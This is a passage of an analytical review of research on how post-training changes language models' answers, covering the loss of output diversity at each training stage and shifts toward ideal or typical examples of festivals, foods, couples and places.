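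Some of these figures may be wrong. In the April 2025 version of the paper, the rows for Claude, Mixtral and Mistral contain exactly the same fractions as some of the Llama rows. One match between unrelated models could be a coincidence, but three suggest a copying mistake. If Llama figures were copied into the other rows, the comparison above still holds. If the copying went the other way, some of the Llama figures are wrong. Rerunning the experiment on the Llama pairs would show whether their figures are correct.

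### Does the share measure a pull toward the ideal?

Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that the prescriptive pull increases with model size and with RLHF or instruction tuning. All five base models put more than half their samples on the ideal side, which suggests that the pull begins in pretraining and that tuning strengthens it. On the project's web page, they list the origin of the ideals as an open question and say they have separated pretraining from RLHF "only coarsely".

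This reading assumes that a model with no pull would score 50%. GPT-4's individual answers show why that may be wrong. For 36 quantities from the human study, 24 of its samples fell on the ideal side. But many of the samples make no sense: 3.7 calories eaten in a day, 3.05 minutes spent on social media, 2.88 dollars of tax evasion. In a second run at temperature 0, all 40 samples were between 2 and 4, and 30 were exactly 3. GPT-4 apparently treated the question as a request for any small number.

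A program that answered 3 to every question would have put 26 of the 36 samples on the ideal side, two more than GPT-4 did. Many of the questions concern bad things, such as lies or bullying, for which the ideal is zero and the average is well above 3. The set of 500 includes these questions and many like them. If tuned Llama models give small round numbers more consistently than base models, their share of samples on the ideal side would rise even without a stronger preference for the ideal.

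Narrowing could also raise the share of answers on the ideal side of the average. Suppose that out of ten drivers, six get no parking tickets in a year, two get one, one gets three and one gets five. The average is one ticket and the ideal is none. A base model that reproduces these frequencies answers on the ideal side 60% of the time. If tuning squares the probabilities and rescales them, as in the earlier example of sharpening, the share rises to 86%. The answers keep the same order of probability, so this is narrowing, not displacement. Many unwanted things have this kind of distribution, with most people near zero and a few far above it.

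A third difficulty is that the average and the ideal come from the same model as the sample, so tuning could change them instead of the sample. If a base model gives an average of 8 lies a week and its tuned version gives 10, a sample of 9 from both models is above the first average but below the second, which puts it on the ideal side only after tuning. Using the same averages and ideals for both models, perhaps from a survey of people, would prevent this.

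The glubbing experiment avoids the problem with skewed distributions because its bell curve is symmetrical, and the prompt sets both the average and the ideal. Running it on the five Llama pairs would test the effect of tuning better than the 500 quantities do.

GPT-4's estimates of medical recovery times are more sensible than its answers about calories. Sivaprasad and colleagues gave it 34 sets of symptoms, one of them listed twice. Its sample fell on the ideal side of its average in 25 cases, matched the average in six and fell on the other side in three. The ideal was usually a faster recovery, so a hospital that relied on such samples could plan to discharge patients too early. Some of the shifts were only from 12.5 to 12, though, which could be due to rounding.

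### Separate evidence from games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, using 120 pairs of base and tuned models to predict over 10,000 choices that people made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. They read each model's probabilities for the possible choices, such as "accept" and "reject", rather than asking it for a number, and checked how well these probabilities matched what people did.

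The base model predicted people's behaviour in these games better than the tuned model in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. When both models received the same plain-text prompt, the base models were still ahead by five to one, so the difference doesn't come only from the chat template. People in these games retaliate, bluff and hold grudges, and tuning seems to make a model underestimate such behaviour.

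The result reversed when the game had only one round. Tuned models then won by about four to one, and their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Tuned models also did better at predicting choices between simple lotteries. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning creates a normative bias, which helps prediction when people behave as theory prescribes and hurts it when they don't.

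Compared with the 500 quantities, this is better evidence that tuning moves a model from what people do toward what they should do. But "should" can refer to what is morally right or to what is strategically rational. Raters may prefer cooperative and fair answers, whereas in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other. A shift toward that equilibrium would be a shift toward calculated self-interest, which people could find objectionable.

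### Grandmothers, salads and vacations

The third experiment by Sivaprasad and colleagues addresses typical examples more directly. GPT-4 rated the same 48 descriptions that participants rated in the human study, covering eight categories such as grandmothers, salads and vacations. The researchers again combined the ratings for "good", "paradigmatic" and "prototypical" into one typicality score.

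Two of the 48 descriptions had equal average and ideal ratings, so no shift could count as toward the ideal. In 39 of the other 46, the typicality rating was on the ideal side of the average rating. It equalled the average rating in five and was on the side away from the ideal in two.

Three of the vacations show how large the effect can be:

| Vacation | Average | Ideal | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
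| Five days in Florida, with crowded beaches | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.17 |
| Two months in Europe, with a private limousine | 0 | 7 | 6.33 |
| Three cold nights in a musty Montana motel | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

GPT-4 rated the European tour as not at all average, yet as a slightly better example of a vacation than the trip to Florida. It rated the Montana trip as fairly average but a poor example.

As in the human study, the word "good" might be responsible for the shift toward the ideal. In the ratings for "prototypical" alone, the shift is weaker but still clear, with 31 of the 46 descriptions moving toward the ideal, 13 staying at the average rating and two moving away.

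This experiment avoids the problem of answers near 3, and it uses descriptions of recognisable things. But it doesn't compare a base model with its tuned version, so it can't show what tuning contributed. GPT-4 might have learned from ordinary text that a grandmother who bakes and knits is a better example than one who goes to casinos. And a model that rates the European tour highly might still name a week at the beach when asked for an example of a vacation.

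### Whose ideal?

A lean toward the ideal could affect people differently depending on whether the model's ideals match theirs. Sivaprasad and colleagues compared GPT-4's shifts for everyday quantities with those of the people in the original study and found almost no correlation (−0.02). They take this as a sign that the model's values may not match human ones.

The correlation is weak evidence for that. If GPT-4 answers about 3 to almost everything, the size of its shift depends mainly on the size of the average, not on any value. Dividing the shift by the distance between the average and the ideal adds another problem. For car washes in a year, GPT-4 put the average at 12.02 and the ideal at 12.00, and its sample was 3.34. The scaled shift is therefore over 400, while most of the others are below 10. One outlier that large can dominate a correlation, unless the researchers left it out.

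People's ideals and GPT-4's agree fairly well, falling on the same side of the average for 30 of the 35 quantities for which the paper lists both human and GPT-4 figures. The five exceptions are car washes, miles walked, coffee, laundry and carbohydrates, which carry little moral weight. GPT-4 was stricter, however. Its ideal was exactly zero for 19 quantities, including underage drinking, for which people's ideal averaged 13.71% of students. Part of this difference comes from averaging, since an average over many people is zero only if nobody gives a higher number. In the experiment with grandmothers and vacations, people's shifts and GPT-4's correlated at 0.33.

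Tuning doesn't necessarily move all models toward the same ideal. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested whether models favour a person's own preferences or the surrounding culture's norms when the two conflict. After instruction tuning, Llama moved furthest toward personal preferences and Qwen moved slightly that way, but DeepSeek and Mistral moved toward cultural norms. A user who wants an unusual wedding might therefore find one tuned model more accommodating than its base model, and another less so.

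### Typical and desirable cities

*Mapping the City Through the Lens of Language Models* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models confuse typical with desirable when the examples have no names. The researchers turned data on 2,000 real cities into anonymous profiles covering 40 indicators, such as population, building density and tree cover. Ten open-weight models rated how typical each profile was of what people mean by a city, one indicator at a time. The ratings were probability-weighted, on a scale from 1 to 7.

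The models favoured large, built-up, fast-growing places with plenty of infrastructure. Averaged over the indicators, Philadelphia and San Antonio ranked highest among the real cities, followed by Vienna, Sofia and Budapest. Tataouine in Tunisia and Bannu in Pakistan were near the bottom. The fifth of profiles that models rated most typical had a median of 500,000 residents, compared with 110,000 for all cities. A model that simply gave larger cities higher ratings would produce the same figure, because the median of its top fifth would be the 90th percentile of population, which is 500,000. The models may therefore rate a city of ten million as more typical still.

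The researchers also had the models rate how desirable 256 of the profiles were. Although they had told the models to ignore desirability when rating typicality, the two sets of ratings ranked the profiles in nearly the same order, with correlations from 0.904 to 0.997 and a median of 0.985.

Those correlations cover only 16 of 60 combinations of model and indicator. In the other 44, at least one of the two ratings was too unreliable, for instance because it changed with the order of the information. Most of the 16 concern population trends or space for shops, offices and other non-residential uses. A model that gives higher ratings to larger numbers, whatever the question, would also produce a near-perfect correlation. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested only models that follow instructions, so their results don't show whether tuning caused the overlap.

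### From ideal to inoffensive

Even if a pull toward ideal examples were proven, that would not establish a pull toward inoffensive ones. An ideal example is also inoffensive when the ideal is the absence of something bad. A school without bullying is both ideal and unlikely to offend anyone, and so is a sweet-natured grandmother who tells stories. Much of the evidence above comes from cases like these.

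The ideal example and the inoffensive one differ when people disagree strongly about what is good. Suppose 100 people rate two dishes for a party from 0 to 10. Seventy give roast pork a 10, while the other 30 object to pork and give it a 0. All 100 give vegetable soup a 6. Pork has the higher average rating, 7 against 6, so a model that favours the ideal would name pork. A model that favours the inoffensive would name soup, since nobody objects to it.

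Ordinary preference tuning would favor the pork. If raters choose the dish they like better, 70% pick pork. With a β of 0.1, tuning then multiplies pork's odds against soup by (70/30)^10, or nearly 4,800. The objections of the other 30% hardly matter, because each comparison records only which answer the rater chose, not how much they minded the other one. Soup would win only if many raters set aside their own taste and considered who might object, which guidelines about harmlessness could encourage.

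Something can also be inoffensive without being ideal. Few people object to plain boiled rice or a bank holiday, but few would call the rice a perfect food or the holiday a perfect festival. A tuned model should name such examples less often than its base model does if tuning pulls it toward the ideal, and more often if tuning pulls it toward the inoffensive.

The regression described earlier could separate the two if it included ratings of how ideal each exemplar is alongside the ratings of offence, and enough exemplars on which those ratings diverge. Roast pork and boiled rice are therefore more useful test cases than the sweet-natured grandmother.

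## How much variety is lost, and at which training stage

Tuned models usually give less varied answers than the models they came from, but researchers disagree about which stage of training is responsible. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) still describes it as unclear whether answers begin to converge during SFT or later, during preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Knowing the stage would help identify the cause. If raters' taste for familiar answers causes the narrowing, most of it should appear during preference tuning, while earlier narrowing would more likely come from the example answers the model learns to imitate.

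### Differences within and between simulated people

Suppose we ask people in two towns which color they associate with chalk. In the first town, each person says white half the time and blue the other half. In the second, half the people always say white and the rest always say blue. The totals are the same in both towns, but only in the second do people differ in how they think of chalk. If we ask everyone twice, one person's two answers will differ as often as two different people's answers in the first town, but will never differ in the second.

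Murthy and colleagues used this idea to compare their five pairs of models. In the colour task, they asked each model for the colour code it most associated with each of 199 words, twice for each of 150 simulated people. They simulated people either by raising the temperature or by putting different text before the question. Some texts described a person's race, gender, home town, age and occupation. Others were unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, with the words in order or scrambled.

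Each simulated person gave two colours. The score is the difference between the distance separating those two colours and the average distance between different people's colours, divided by √2 and averaged over people. Human participants scored 15.82, and every model scored far lower. The preference-tuned models scored on average 0.495 lower than their counterparts, a difference equal to about 3% of the human score.

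A weakness of the published formula is that it ignores the sign of each person's gap before averaging. In the first town, someone who says white twice has a distance of zero, and someone who says white and then blue has a large distance. Both are equally far from the average distance between people, so the first town gets the same score as the second. A lower score may therefore mean only that a model's colours vary less overall. Murthy and colleagues' plots of the average distances are better evidence. They show that one simulated person's answers differ about as much as two simulated people's do, whereas one real person's answers differ less than two real people's.

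The similarity task covered ten animals and ten American politicians. A clustering program looked for groups of people with similar judgements and estimated the probability that a population holds more than one concept of each word. For people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Only a few of the non-aligned models reached the human level, and preference tuning lowered the probability by 0.079 on average. The table compares each preference-tuned model with its partner.

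| Pair | Colours | Similarity judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Openchat and Starling | Similar or lower | Generally lower |
| Mistral-Instruct and Zephyr-Mistral | Similar or lower | Generally lower |
| Gemma-Instruct and Zephyr-Gemma | Similar or lower, except when temperature varied | No clear drop |
| Tulu and Tulu-DPO | Tulu excluded | Generally lower |
| Llama and Llama-Chat | Llama excluded | Llama excluded |

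Murthy and colleagues excluded a model from a task if 70% or more of its answers were unusable, which removed Llama, their only base model, from both tasks. The remaining results are evidence that preference tuning takes away a little more variety from models that have already had other post-training, but they don't show how much variety those models had lost before preference tuning.

The models also didn't reproduce people's greater disagreement about politicians. Murthy and colleagues speculate that developers pay special attention to political subjects during alignment, which would fit the hypothesis about inoffensive examples. But the non-aligned models mostly didn't show the difference either, so preference tuning can't be the whole explanation.

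Two real people chosen at random agreed on about half of the similarity judgements. Two simulated people agreed that often or less, but their disagreements were mostly random, and they did not form groups that shared a concept. For the word "skin", some models gave a wider range of colours than the human participants, who tended to choose light tones.

### Three training routes from one base model

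To find out where variety disappears, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters. All of them come from the same base model, by three routes:

- **Think** learns to write out its reasoning before answering. Its SFT stage uses about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
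- **Instruct** answers directly. It starts from the SFT version of Think and has a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. It then has DPO and reinforcement learning too.
- **RL-Zero** skips SFT and DPO. Six versions learn by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or general tasks.

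Karouzos and colleagues had each model answer every prompt 16 times, across 15 tasks. They removed any written-out reasoning, converted the final answers into embeddings and measured the average distance between them. A distance of zero would mean that all 16 answers had the same meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

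| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | −7 | 93% |

By a related measure, 16 answers from the base model were about as varied as 3.4 completely different ones. For the final Think and Instruct models, the figure was about 1.8.

The Instruct model started its SFT from Think's SFT version rather than from the base model, so the Instruct row reflects two rounds of SFT. The first round reduced diversity to 38% of the base model's, and the second raised it to 62%.

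The main reason to look at the training data as well as the method is that SFT teaches a model to reproduce the range of answers in its examples. If two similar models wrote all the examples, that range is narrow, and a model that imitates the examples well will give a narrow range of answers too. Examples from more sources can widen the range again. But Karouzos and colleagues point out that part of this recovery could come from retraining a model that had already collapsed.

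The amount of variety DPO removed also depended on the earlier training. DPO accounted for much of the loss in Instruct, which still had a good deal of variety at that point, but it had little effect on Think, which had little left. A study of only one of these models could therefore misjudge how much DPO reduces variety in general.

The two routes also differ in their starting points and in whether the examples contain reasoning, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the data. They end with nearly the same diversity, so the data may affect when a model loses variety more than how much it loses in total. Also, tuned models wrote the SFT examples. If preference tuning had already narrowed GPT-4's answers, Olmo could have learned the narrower range by imitation. The loss would then appear at the SFT stage even though GPT-4's preference tuning had caused it.

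RL-Zero's 93% shows that reinforcement learning does not have to remove much variety, even without a KL penalty, which none of these models had. But the RL-Zero models are much less capable than Think. They answered 50% to 61% of grade-school math problems correctly on the first try, while Think answered 93% correctly.

The average also covers large differences between versions. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, three of the six RL-Zero versions kept only 49% to 56% of the base model's diversity, while the other three kept about 97% or more. The type of reward doesn't explain this, since one version trained with rewards for code kept 56% and another kept 98%.

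### Lost errors and lost valid answers

Less variety can be an improvement. Suppose a base model, when asked for a prime number between 10 and 20, answers 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19 equally often. If tuning removes only 15, it corrects a mistake, but if the tuned model always answers 13, it has also lost three valid answers.

Post-training can reduce diversity by removing wrong answers or by making correct answers more alike. To separate these effects, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks whose answers a program can check. They measured diversity among all the answers, then among only the correct ones, where any remaining drop must come from the second effect.

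| Task | Share of the drop that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57% to 64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Less than 10% |

Following format instructions is the task most like "Name a festival", because many different texts can satisfy a format instruction, just as any real festival correctly answers the request. If the analogy holds, most of the variety a tuned model loses when it names festivals would be valid answers. But the analogy is loose, and if a base model responds to the request with more quiz questions, tuning would also remove many errors.

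None of the 15 tasks requires the model to name a member of a category. Summaries have to follow a source text, and mathematics problems have one right answer. The closest tasks are the four open-ended ones: Alpaca, the story prompts in WritingPrompts, the contested topics in PRISM and the varied requests in WildBench. The next table gives the share of the base model's diversity that remained on these four, with news summaries (XSum) for contrast.

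| Task | Think after SFT | Think, final | Instruct after SFT | Instruct after DPO | Instruct, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 44% | 46% | 53% | 38% | 35% |
| WritingPrompts | 44% | 37% | 51% | 42% | 37% |
| PRISM | 25% | 22% | 35% | 24% | 22% |
| WildBench | 48% | 52% | 39% | 36% | 35% |
| XSum | 20% | 20% | 63% | 18% | 18% |

On the open-ended tasks, both routes had lost about half or more of their variety by the end of SFT. DPO then reduced variety in the Instruct route by another 2 to 16 points. DPO's average reduction of 23 points comes mostly from news summaries, algebra, geometry and other tasks unlike naming. Judging by the open-ended tasks, SFT accounts for a larger share of the loss on requests like "Name a festival" than the averages suggest.

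PRISM lost the most variety of the four, which is worrying because it covers questions on which people legitimately disagree. Karouzos and colleagues stress that they measured how far answers spread and cannot tell which points of view disappeared. Their results are evidence of less variety, but do not show whether the order of the answers changed.

They also tested whether reasoning before answering caused Think's loss of diversity, by making it answer without reasoning. This made little difference on the open-ended tasks. They conclude that it restored diversity on no task, but in their own figures for summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model went from under half of the base model's diversity to over 90%. The quality of its summaries fell sharply without reasoning, so much of the regained variety may consist of bad summaries.

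### Stage by stage on other models

A second family of models gives a similar picture with a different measure. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, collected ten responses per prompt from each of four stages of OLMo 2 7B. They then had a separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B, read the ten responses in sequence. If the responses are alike, the first nine make the tenth easy to predict. The score is

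score = C × a

where a is how unpredictable the last response remains, in bits per byte of text. C measures how plausible the responses are one at a time. It equals 2 to the power of −h, where h is their average unpredictability without the other responses. Random text is hard to predict at any point, so without C it would count as extremely diverse.

| Prompts | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
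|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| NoveltyBench | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

SFT accounts for 76% of the total drop in variety on the general instructions and 63% on NoveltyBench, which measures how many meaningfully different answers a model gives. DPO accounts for most of the rest.

Two features of the method limit what we can conclude about naming. The tuned models received each prompt in their chat template and the base model received it as plain text, so the drop at SFT includes the effect of the template. Khoriaty and colleagues also cut the responses to each prompt to a common length and discarded the prompt if that length was under 50 bytes, which removed 61 of the 100 NoveltyBench prompts. Prompts that models answer with only a name, such as the name of a festival, would have been among the most likely to be removed.

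Parikh did use one-word answers, and ran the 96 requests from the census on successive training stages of three open models, OLMo 3.1 32B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. Each stage answered every request 20 times, and Parikh measured how far its answers were from those of the 105 models in the main census. Most of the change again came from SFT, which lowered entropy and moved the answers closer to those of other models. DPO and reinforcement learning changed little after that, though in Tülu 3 they moved the answers slightly away from the common ones.

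In the same test, Parikh took the six or so answers in each category that were most often a model's favourite in the census, and checked which one the base model ranked first. It was the most common favourite in 56% to 68% of categories, depending on the base model, compared with 17% by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but the favourite's share of the probability on those answers rose from 44% to 58%. Raising every probability to the power 1.4 would have the same effect if the other answers had equal shares.

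That pattern looks like narrowing, because the base model already preferred the answer that most tuned models give, and SFT made it more dominant. But the pattern doesn't rule out displacement, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. If SFT moved the common answer into first place in five categories and out of first place in five others, the figure would still be 68%. Parikh's list also contains only answers that other models favour, so an example that was popular in the base model and rare in all the others could disappear without affecting the result.

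### Can lower randomness explain the change?

If tuning only narrows a model's answers, its most likely answer stays the same, so we can detect displacement without listing all the answers. Suppose 60% of people choose option A and 40% choose option B. The table compares three models by their average log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to what people chose, and by how often the model's more likely option matches a person's choice.

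| Model | Probability of A | Log loss | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as people | 60% | 0.67 | 60% |
| Narrowed | 90% | 0.98 | 60% |
| Displaced | 40% | 0.75 | 40% |

Narrowing and displacement both raise the log loss, but only displacement lowers the number of matches.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how well base and tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted each response in transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments. The transcripts contain nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants.

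The base model had a lower log loss than its tuned version in almost every comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for models tuned to reason. Differences under 0.2 are small by the usual convention, but the gap between base and tuned models has grown. For Qwen's instruction-tuned models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models became better at predicting people.

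Binz and colleagues then counted matches in the experiments where participants chose from a fixed set of options. The tuned models also had fewer matches than their base models, across families and sizes. Less randomness alone would not have changed the count, so tuning must have changed which option the models ranked first in at least some cases. This is stronger evidence of displacement than any diversity measure can provide.

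These results don't show that tuned models would name different festivals, because most of the experiments involve gambles, games, learning from rewards or reasoning problems, where tuning may move a model toward the correct answer and away from a common human mistake. The gap was largest for reasoning and language experiments. In some of the language experiments, people give the first words they associate with a cue, which is close to naming examples, but the published results combine these with other tasks, such as judging whether a string of letters is a word.

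Tuned models may also match fewer responses because they make less use of the participant's earlier answers, which appear in each transcript and can help predict the next one. That would reduce matches even if a tuned model's preferences among the options were otherwise the same as the base model's.

Binz and colleagues added details about the participant, such as age, nationality and education, before the transcript, but the predictions hardly changed for either kind of model. Murthy and colleagues used similar descriptions to simulate people, so their simulated people may have resembled real individuals less than the descriptions suggest.

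### Models that vary too much

All of these studies find a loss of variety or of human likeness, but a tuned model can also be more varied than people are. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt are identical, which is 1 divided by the effective number of exemplars. They divide the model's figure by the figure for people:

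R = Σ q(y)² / Σ p(y)²

where q(y) is the model's probability for answer y and p(y) is the share of people who give it. An R above 1 means that the model repeats itself more than people do, and an R below 1 means that it is too varied.

If b(y) stands for the model's error on each answer, q(y) − p(y), then

R − 1 = (Σ b(y)² + 2 Σ p(y) b(y)) / Σ p(y)²

The first sum can't be negative, so errors tend to make a model repetitive. The second sum is negative when the model gives too little probability to the answers people give most often, and it can outweigh the first. Suppose people name beer, wine, juice and tea in the proportions 40, 30, 20 and 10, and a model names each a quarter of the time. The first sum is 0.05, twice the second is −0.10, and the denominator is 0.30, so R is 0.83 and the model is too varied. When the result depends on chance, such as which data were sampled for training,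 the average R also includes a third term for variation between training runs, which always increases repetition.

Skobelev and colleagues trained thousands of small models on invented languages and confirmed that both outcomes occur. Models with random starting weights were too varied when trained on the smallest amounts of data, but most were too repetitive when trained on more.

The evidence from full-sized models is thinner and comes from four tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Qwen, tested on programming problems. Before any further training, both Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike than people's, while both Qwen models wrote programs that were less alike. Median R, calculated from similarity in program structure instead of exact matches, ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 across the four models. But the human programs had all passed the tests for their problem,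 while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Some of the extra variety in Qwen's programs could therefore come from wrong solutions, the kind of variety that Karouzos and colleagues try to separate out.

These ratios also don't contradict the stage-by-stage results, because they compare the models with people, not with a base model. Qwen could have lost half its variety during post-training and still have more than human programmers do.

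On survey questions, the models chose among fixed answers as members of a given demographic group. Three of the four were too repetitive, with a median R between 1.61 and 2.92, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had an R close to 1 on all three surveys. SFT on people's answers eventually brought every model within 10% of the human level, but with too few examples it made Qwen3.5-2B much more repetitive, raising its R on one American survey from 0.99 to as much as 2.22. Like Olmo's second round of SFT, this shows that imitation can add or remove variety, depending on which examples are used and how many.

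Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model whose probabilities are close to people's must also have about the right amount of variety. The reverse isn't true. For example, Qwen3.5-2B had an almost perfect R before post-training, but it would have had to move about a third or more of its probability between options to match people's answers to a typical survey question.

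## Which festivals, foods and families models put forward

No published study seems to have compared a base model with its tuned version on the festivals, foods or families they name. Parikh's census comes closest because it covers holidays and foods, but its stage-by-stage results are totals across all categories, so they would not show a change in how the holidays rank.

The other evidence comes from tuned models tested alone, a few base models tested alone, and research on related subjects, chiefly places.

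### Festivals

GPT-4o's default festival in English appears to be Christmas. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, Christmas was always the model's first suggestion to the Indian writers. "Family and friends" was also one of its most common phrases when people wrote about festivals.

While preparing the experiment, Agarwal and colleagues tried adding "Give American suggestions" to GPT-4o's instructions. The model defaulted to Western examples either way, but switched to Indian ones when the writer's text gave an Indian context. The training text could explain the Western default as well as tuning does.

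Christmas is a religious festival, so GPT-4o was not avoiding religion altogether. But many people celebrate it without religion, and few English speakers would object to it as an example. Christmas is therefore a poor test of whether tuning favours inoffensive festivals, because its familiarity alone would make it a likely answer.

Counts of how often models name rowdy, political or mournful festivals are hard to find. The experiment with Indian writers can't replace them, because if the first suggestion is always Christmas, a harmless kite festival is as absent as the running of the bulls. To find out whether tuning treats those two festivals differently, a researcher would need the exact probability of each before and after tuning.

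*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a model's description of an invented holiday, "National Gratitude Day", with family walks, shared meals, volunteering, gratitude journals and thank-you cards. It gives an idea of what an inoffensive festival might look like, but it is weak evidence about what models produce by default because it is a single example and the researchers had steered the model.

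Counting names would also miss changes in how people describe a festival. Agarwal and colleagues found that Indians who wrote with AI suggestions described their own food and festivals from a more Western perspective. An essay can still be about Diwali but leave out details that an Indian reader would expect.

### Foods

The best evidence on food comes from a base model. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) had OLMo-7B continue sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". They collected 300 continuations for each of 110 cultures. They chose this model because its training text is public and searchable, so they could check where its answers might have come from.

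For each food, the researchers calculated what share of the documents mentioning it also discuss a given culture prominently. If one culture's share was far higher than the others', they counted the food as memorised by the model for that culture. Miso soup met this criterion for Japan. They put foods that the model gave for at least half of the cultures, including chicken, rice and meat, in a separate group.

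| Kind of food | Example | Average share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Given for at least half of all cultures | Chicken | 79.2% |
| Memorised for a different culture | Churrasco, a Brazilian barbecue, for Chile | 11% |
| A vaguer version of a known dish | "Grilled chicken" for ayam goreng | 4.9% |
| Memorised for the culture in the prompt | Miso soup for Japan | 4.1% |

The model produced 2,370 different foods, but the 98 in the top row made up nearly four fifths of its responses. The share of foods memorised for the culture in the prompt ranged from 0% for Trinidad to 42.2% for Mexico. Cultures that appear in more of the training documents tended to have more memorised foods (correlation 0.67).

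Some of the foods in the second row are good answers. Li, Goel and colleagues count biryani as an Indian dish that the model also gives for Pakistan, but it is just as ordinary a dinner there. The third row does include losses of detail. "Grilled chicken" is also an inaccurate simplification of ayam goreng, which is Indonesian fried chicken.

The method probably makes the range look narrower than it is. At each step, the program kept only the 50 most probable tokens and then dropped the least likely of those, which removes rare dishes. The word "probably" in the prompt also favors common answers. Even so, these results are evidence that a model can rely heavily on a few examples before any post-training.

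Those few examples also happen to be inoffensive. Chicken is acceptable to many people who avoid pork or beef for religious reasons, and "meat" doesn't specify the animal. OLMo-7B gave these answers without any preference tuning, most likely because the words are so common. A researcher who saw the same answers from a tuned model might still attribute them to its developer having trained it to be cautious.

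GPT-4o's first food suggestions in the Indian experiment, pizza and sushi, don't look especially cautious either, since many people dislike the idea of raw fish. The question asked for a favourite, and both foods are popular in many countries, which may be enough to explain the choices.

Neither study set out to track pork, offal, insects or alcohol, so the effect of tuning on these is unknown. A direct test would be fairly easy, because OLMo-7B has an instruction-tuned version, which Li, Goel and colleagues used only to write definitions of foods. A researcher could give the base and tuned versions the same sentence about a German or Filipino neighbour, for whom pork is an ordinary dinner. If tuning narrows the range of answers, whatever the base model already favoured would gain share, including pork if it came first. If tuning favours inoffensive food, pork dishes would lose more share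 than chicken dishes that were equally common and familiar to begin with. Alcohol would need a different sentence, because this one is about what the neighbour likes to eat.

### Couples and households

Research on families in generated text covers couples better than households. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small tuned model from Anthropic, for a very short, realistic love story about a nurse. In other runs, Rios-Sialer supplied the opening words "At the altar, the nurse and her partner" or "At the altar, the nurse and his partner". The model wrote 201 stories for each version. Three other models judged the nurse's gender and the kind of couple, and the table gives their average verdicts.

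| Opening | Female nurse | Male nurse | Different-sex couple | Same-sex couple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 1.7% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| "her partner" | 99.2% | 0.7% | 99.2% | 0.7% |
| "his partner" | 11.6% | 86.7% | 68.3% | 19.9% |

Without an opening, none of the 200 stories had a same-sex couple. If the true rate were 2%, that would happen about 2% of the time, and if it were 1%, 13% of the time. The result suggests a rate below about 2%, but testing whether tuning lowered it would require a comparison with Claude's base model, which Anthropic has not released. Asking for a realistic story may also have favoured the most common kind of couple.

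The third row is harder to explain by the frequency of same-sex couples alone. Changing one pronoun raised their share to about a fifth, so the model associates them with male nurses in particular. In some of the other stories, the model added a new male character and made the nurse a woman again, even though the opening had made the nurse a man.

A love story doesn't usually reveal whether the couple has children or lives with grandparents. *Knowledge Distillation from Large Language Models for Household Energy Modeling* (2025) had models generate families directly for six countries, including India, Sweden and Brazil. Its prompt listed nuclear, extended and joint families and asked for five different types per country, so the variety in the answers reflects the request.

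Bedtime stories have a similar problem. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) used the prompt "I am the [narrator] telling a short bedtime story to my [gender] child", where the narrator could be a grandmother, an aunt or an older brother. A grandmother may therefore appear in a story because the prompt mentioned her. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) cites another study of bedtime stories, in which characters varied little in ethnicity and economic background, but these traits are different from household make-up.

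This literature seems to lack counts of single-parent, extended and childless households, at least for prompts that don't specify the kind of family. If a prompt uses the word "family", a model might leave out couples without children because some people wouldn't call them a family, rather than because of bias. Asking it to describe "the household next door" would avoid this problem.

### Places

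Researchers have measured places more thoroughly, and their results show the risk of relying on one prompt. In *Geography According to ChatGPT*, Janowicz, Mai and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1 for a country 200 times with each of two nearly identical requests, at a temperature of 0.3. "Name a country, please" produced Japan 168 times, while "Please name a country" produced Canada 104 times. A third country, Brazil, appeared only when they raised the temperature to 1, so the remaining answers at 0.3 were presumably Canada for the first request and Japan for the second.

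The low temperature exaggerates the effect of the wording. Raising the ratio between the two countries to the power 0.3 gives an estimate of the model's original probabilities:

| Request | Japan's share at 0.3 | Estimated share at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Name a country, please" | 84% | 62% |
| "Please name a country" | 48% | 49% |

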